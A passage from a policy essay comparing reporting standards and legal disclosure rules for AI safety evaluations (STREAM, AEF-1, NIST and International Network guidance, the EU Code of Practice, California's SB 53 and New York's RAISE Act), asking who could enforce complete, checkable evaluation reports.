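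None of these measures stops deliberate concealment. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Medical journals had been asking authors to follow CONSORT since 1996.

### Too many standards

A developer looking for guidance on evaluation reports can choose among STREAM, VERSIO-AI, Evaluation Cards, the Forum's tiers, government guidance and several NIST documents. In August 2026 NIST announced another framework, TEVV-Athlon, for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. NIST has also outlined a draft on AI testing. It intends to pass the draft to the committee that represents the United States in international standards work, and will then have no special influence over the text.

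OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announces that the company has helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. OpenAI lists eight other standards groups and industry bodies it takes part in, though some deal with subjects such as the origin of images. Appia's stated purpose is to make standards work together, but it is also one more organization writing specifications.

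Overlap does little harm where the documents agree. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guidance to complement NIST's, and refers readers to NIST for detail. Conflict is a more serious problem, because a developer that follows the Forum's tiers will withhold most of its elicitation methods and then fail STREAM's elicitation criterion unless an independent body vouches for them. A company can also choose, from several standards, the one that its existing report satisfies.

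The practical remedy is a single set of answers that serves several purposes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary developer, shows how this could work for company policies. It draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53. A similar template for evaluation results could mark which standards each answer satisfies, so that a developer would write each fact once.

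### Who could act as the editor?

In the medical trials, disclosure improved most clearly when an editor who could still reject the paper sent an expert's requests in a letter. AI developers publish their own model reports, so nobody outside the company has to approve them. Anyone taking on the editor's role would need some leverage, such as control over access to a market or an independent reputation that the developer wants to benefit from.

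#### Government evaluators

The International Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. It advises outside evaluators to keep full logs of the model's work and the automated grader's judgments, and to record the model version, hosting provider, settings and exact version of the code. It also advises them to check the grader against human judgments on a representative sample. The Network describes preregistration as best practice and uses an unusually strict definition, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and review a draft of the results report before they begin setting up the model for testing.

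These recommendations mostly concern what evaluators should do and record, which is broader than what they should publish. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't settle how to report a threshold.

Canada's guidance covers publication and interpretation. It proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the methods, the model and its settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The description of methods should include the prompt and version of an AI grader or the instructions given to human graders, and how far people checked automated scores. Nearly every result should have a confidence interval.

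Neither document is binding. In February 2026, UK AISI listed what to share and how flexible report templates should be as open questions for the Network, and Canada's answer is one member's view. Government institutes still have some leverage, because developers like to cite their tests. OpenAI, for example, describes its work with the US and UK institutes as testing partnerships. An institute could refuse to let a developer cite its findings unless the developer answered a short list of questions in its model report, though the developer might then stop offering early access.

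#### Evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio helped develop the standard, has adopted it, and explains how it applies each part. SecureBio discloses which model configurations it could use and for how long, the tools and settings, the results, and its funding. If its access was too limited to assess a risk properly, it says so in its public report.

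Much of the standard protects the evaluator's independence. SecureBio controls its own analysis and accepts no funding that depends on its findings. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavorable results. When publication is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement next to the company's, so that readers can see whether the company has quoted SecureBio out of context.

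AEF-1's rules cover only the part of an evaluation done by outside evaluators. They bind the organizations that adopt them, not the developer, and SecureBio's account mentions no outside body that checks compliance. An evaluator can decline a job on bad terms, but the developer can then look for a less demanding evaluator or go without one. AEF-1 will have more force if most respected evaluators adopt it.

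#### Developers and NIST

Developers could agree to hold each other to a checklist, but their joint documents so far describe practices without enforcing them. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments (2025) outlines how member companies carry them out "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is. Companies also have little incentive to expose a competitor's omissions if their own reports have similar ones.

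NIST has more authority but cannot require anyone to use a checklist. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, meant for "voluntary adoption". Documents like this can acquire legal weight indirectly. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they approach incorporating national and international standards into their safety frameworks. If NIST or an international body adopted a reporting checklist, a large developer could still decline to use it but would have to explain that choice publicly.

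### What the law requires

#### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed legal reporting rules are in the EU Code. Before selling a model that may pose large-scale risks, a developer that has signed the Code gives the AI Office a report with all relevant evaluation results. The report describes the tests and tasks, how the evaluators scored them and drew out the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance. It also covers the resources available to the evaluators and the conditions under which the developer's safety argument would no longer hold.

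The Code includes something like the expiry rule that other AI checklists lack. Under it, a developer updates its report when the argument for safety has materially weakened, for instance because the model has gained new tools, can use more computing power per task, or gets different results under better evaluation methods. The developer also updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

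The list of contents doesn't include the grader's error rates, the runs left out of a score, or whether the developer set its thresholds beforehand. The AI Office could ask about all of these. It receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, so dangerous details are much less of a problem than in a public document. But developers may submit the report through a secure channel, and outside researchers may never see it.

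Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that demonstrate compliance another way. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel developers to hand over model reports and other documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the first of three escalating steps. The office can also test models itself, require changes and, in serious cases, request a model's withdrawal. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office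 prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". These dialogues resemble an editor's request for revisions and could work well if staff compare each report with a fixed checklist. Otherwise, two companies might have to answer quite different questions.

#### California and New York

SB 53 requires public disclosure, but in much less detail. California's legislature found a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Yet under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must only publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which they can include in an ordinary model report. Disclosure that matches industry best practice is "encouraged, but not required". A company could comply with a few paragraphs that don't report a sample size, grader or confidence interval.

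Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Amendments reduced this maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of revenue for any of them. The same amendments removed assessments of models that companies use internally from the public reports. Large developers instead send summaries of these assessments to a state emergency office, which keeps them confidential.

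The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring reproducibility. It would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it nearer to California's law. The final version centers on published safety frameworks and prompt reports of serious incidents, and it takes effect in January 2027.

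### Who has adopted what

| Document | Evaluation detail | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network's guidance | Records of versions, settings, elicitation attempts and grader checks | No | No outside body |
| Canada's guidance | Purpose, methods, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | No | No outside body |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Access, funding, methods, results and redactions | Only evaluators that adopt it | The evaluator itself |
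| Forum's reporting tiers | General methods, main results and limitations in public | No | No outside body |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Practices for automated benchmark tests | No | No outside body |
| EU Code | All relevant results, with scoring, elicitation and random samples | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding duties | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Yes | California's Attorney General |

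Firm evidence of adoption is scarce. SecureBio has publicly committed to AEF-1. The EU Code is the most widely accepted set of reporting rules for AI safety evaluations, since most of the relevant developers have signed it. No developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM, although several consulted on it. In the 2025 audit by Reed and colleagues, developers met some of STREAM's criteria because they already disclosed those details, not because they had adopted the standard.

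A developer's signature on the EU Code is also weak evidence of what its reports contain. Hundreds of medical journals endorsed the STARD checklist, but the papers they published continued to omit much of it, and researchers discovered this only because the papers were public. Nobody outside the AI Office can check reports under the EU Code for similar omissions unless developers publish the reports or the office releases its own count of which items they include.
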